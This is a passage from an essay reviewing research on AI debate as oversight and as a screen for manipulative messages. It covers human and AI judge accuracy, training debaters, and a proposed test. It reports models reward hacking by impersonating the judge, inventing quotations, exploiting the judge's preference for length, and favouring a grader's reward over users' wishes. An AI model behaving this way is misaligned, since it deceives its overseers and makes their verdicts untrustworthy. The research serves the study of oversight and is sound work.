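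In the same experiments, almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening objection, and further replies made no measurable difference. The models' limits may be part of the reason. Irving told 80,000 Hours in August 2026 that models' back-and-forth reasoning breaks down after a few turns, whereas human debates can last for hours and include hundreds of exchanges. He concluded that current experiments don't test the kind of debate that superintelligent systems would have. They also don't test whether a long debate could narrow a dispute over a 300-page prospectus to one figure.

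### Human judges and contested claims

Carro and colleagues used only an AI judge in their study of moral dilemmas. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they also recruited 507 people as judges. The debates covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a true general belief about their subject and half with a false one. They chose between two narrower statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

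| Judge | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One adviser | 51% | 49% |
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One adviser | 84% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72% | 48% |

The debate group's accuracy rose 16 points, but it started out lower than that of the group with one adviser. Afterwards the two groups differed by only 9 points, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of about 90 and 80 people. The AI results vary so much between models that an operator would have to test any model judge before using it. Claude Sonnet 4's drop in accuracy after debates could be due to chance, but Gemma's is too large for that.

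Even after a debate, 58 per cent accuracy is far too low for a screen that acts on the judge's verdict. If a judge were right about 58 per cent of manipulative messages and 58 per cent of harmless ones, a verdict of "manipulative" would raise the probability of manipulation from 0.1 per cent to only 0.14 per cent. People who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but only 28 per cent of participants were that confident. Judges with 58 per cent accuracy could still be useful in training, where the first speaker only needs to be more likely to win with the truth than with a lie.

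Discussion among judges gave no benefit beyond that of voting. Human groups were 63 per cent accurate after reading the debate and 62 per cent after discussing it. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49 to 44 per cent when the researchers made them reach a consensus. When one copy disagreed with the other two, it was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved through discussion, from 58 to 64 per cent. An operator who wants several judges should therefore have them vote separately, or at least use different models.

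In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge true and false claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many of them had strong opinions. The judges could not see the scientific articles that the AI advisers cited. Debate made them about 10 percentage points more accurate than a single adviser did, and it helped people with mainstream views more than it helped sceptics. This suggests that debate can work on contested subjects, but a screen for manipulative messages would have to protect sceptical readers too, and a sceptical judge may be harder to convince that a message is misleading.

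### What training does to debaters

Most of these experiments used models that hadn't been trained to win debates. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a model by having it debate copies of itself about stories that the judge couldn't see. The training made an AI judge about 4 percentage points more accurate, whereas earlier attempts had produced no significant gain. Training a lone adviser to persuade the judge produced no such improvement.

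The most informative training experiment so far comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), which studied training in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking is when a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. One model played both "Alice", who solved a difficult maths problem, and "Bob", who criticised the solution. The judge, a weaker model, voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes that the answer was right, and Bob's was the remainder. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

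When the researchers trained Alice without Bob, it soon learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and Alice's accuracy fell while its reward rose. When Bob took part, the judge stayed about as accurate as before. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with Bob, compared with 72.6 without Bob and 77.3 when the researchers rewarded right answers directly.

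The two-point gain is small and comes from only four training runs with debate and three without. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, because an operator training debaters on messages that nobody can label wouldn't know when accuracy had started to fall, and so wouldn't know when to stop.

The researchers also tested an AI that started out dishonest by telling Alice to give wrong answers. At first it did, and once it wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly mild, since a written instruction is probably easier to overcome than a habit or goal from earlier training.

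Training did not make Bob honest. Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions and often conceded early in training, but rarely did by the end because its reward depended only on Alice losing. In an email screen, a second debater like Bob would force a full debate over nearly every harmless message. Letting the debaters agree might prevent this, but preliminary runs that allowed draws did no better than training Alice alone. Neither did runs with a critic that didn't train alongside Alice. This is a drawback of using another company's model as the critic to prevent collusion, since that model wouldn't train with Alice either.

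When Bob could write as much as it liked, it also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. Its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left Bob less room to explain subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to fool the judge unless something restricts them. They contrast their result with another experiment on easier maths problems, in which solutions improved but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections.

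With a weaker judge, which had to give a short answer without reasoning first, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply restored accuracy to nearly the level reached with the better judge. A second round can therefore help during training, even though Elasky and colleagues found that it didn't help without training. But Alice's replies also contained accusations and words in all capitals. Screening software could at least catch invented quotations.

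Finding a flaw and convincing a judge of it also proved to be different skills. Bob learned to say correctly whether a solution was right when the researchers rewarded it for doing so. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdict was hard to change or its votes were too random to learn from. A second speaker might therefore recognise that clause 14 matters long before it learns to show a judge why.

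Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train prover-estimator debaters in *When Debate Fails*, using small Llama models and questions about long stories. They trained the estimator on a stronger model's verdicts on individual claims, and the prover with rewards. According to the abstract, the debaters converged on "degenerate strategies" that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information, but the results look more like a failure to learn anything. The prover barely changed during training, and the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent. In the debate they print, the estimator gave probabilities near 50 per cent throughout, and the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

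Guan and Hou argue that this reflects a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what models can learn in training, and isn't just a matter of scale. Their evidence can't distinguish between these explanations, because most runs used a model with one billion parameters, and the largest, with eight billion, took four days to complete 120 rounds. They also kept the debates short and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so they didn't test the problem that prover-estimator debate is supposed to solve. The experiment does show that an honest equilibrium in theory doesn't help debaters that can't yet break a claim into sensible parts.

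Even when training works, it may teach a debater to aim for the judge's approval instead of the truth, because that approval earns the reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They trained each version further on invented documents, which led it to believe that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what they believed the grader would reward.

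The conflict between grader and user matters because, without it, a model that adopts a style it believes the grader likes may be guessing that users like it too. An operator could test a first speaker the same way, by training a copy to believe that the judge rewards alarms while readers want accuracy. If the copy began raising false alarms, it would be honest only as long as it thought the judge rewarded honesty. Such a speaker would be especially risky in a screen that holds full debates over only a sample of messages.

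### A test of screening itself

The debaters in these experiments never argued about whether a text was safe to read. In the story experiments, the judge couldn't see the text, but the debate was about what the story said, and the story's author wasn't trying to mislead the debaters. In the coding, logic and maths experiments, the judge could see everything and the question had a definite answer. In the experiments on scientific claims, the danger was that the judge would believe something false, whereas Larkfield's email misleads Ruth with true sentences.

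A closer test would need messages whose effect on readers is known. Researchers could prepare pairs of messages about the same investment, charity or policy, one honest and one in which an AI system tries to get a particular decision by any means. Volunteers would read one message and make a small real decision, such as how to use a £1 bonus. Later they would receive all the relevant facts, including how the message was written, and could change their decisions. The researchers would label a message manipulative if far more readers reversed their decisions after it than after its honest counterpart. This comes close to measuring what people would reject on informed reflection.

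Two AI systems would then debate each message before human and AI judges who hadn't read it, while software checked the quotations. The researchers would compare the results with those of a single AI screener using the same amount of computation, because debate would be worth running only if it did better. They should count missed manipulation and false alarms separately, and ask the human judges before and after each debate what they thought of the offer or policy. If judges came away keener on Larkfield's orchards, the debate would have passed on the influence it was meant to block. The researchers would then train the message-writing AI against the screen and run the whole test again.

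The test would need many manipulative messages. Even if a screen caught all of 299, the researchers could be 95 per cent confident only that it missed fewer than 1 per cent of messages like them. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a screen that misses 5 per cent from one that misses 10 per cent, they would need about 430 manipulative messages for each screen. If 50 people read each of those messages and 50 read its honest counterpart, labelling the set for one screen would take 43,000 readings.

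A £1 decision also can't reproduce the pressure on someone deciding what to do with her savings. The method would work only where researchers can supply the missing facts. It couldn't label the patient moral arguments that worried Wei Dai, because nobody can give volunteers the facts about what they ought to value.
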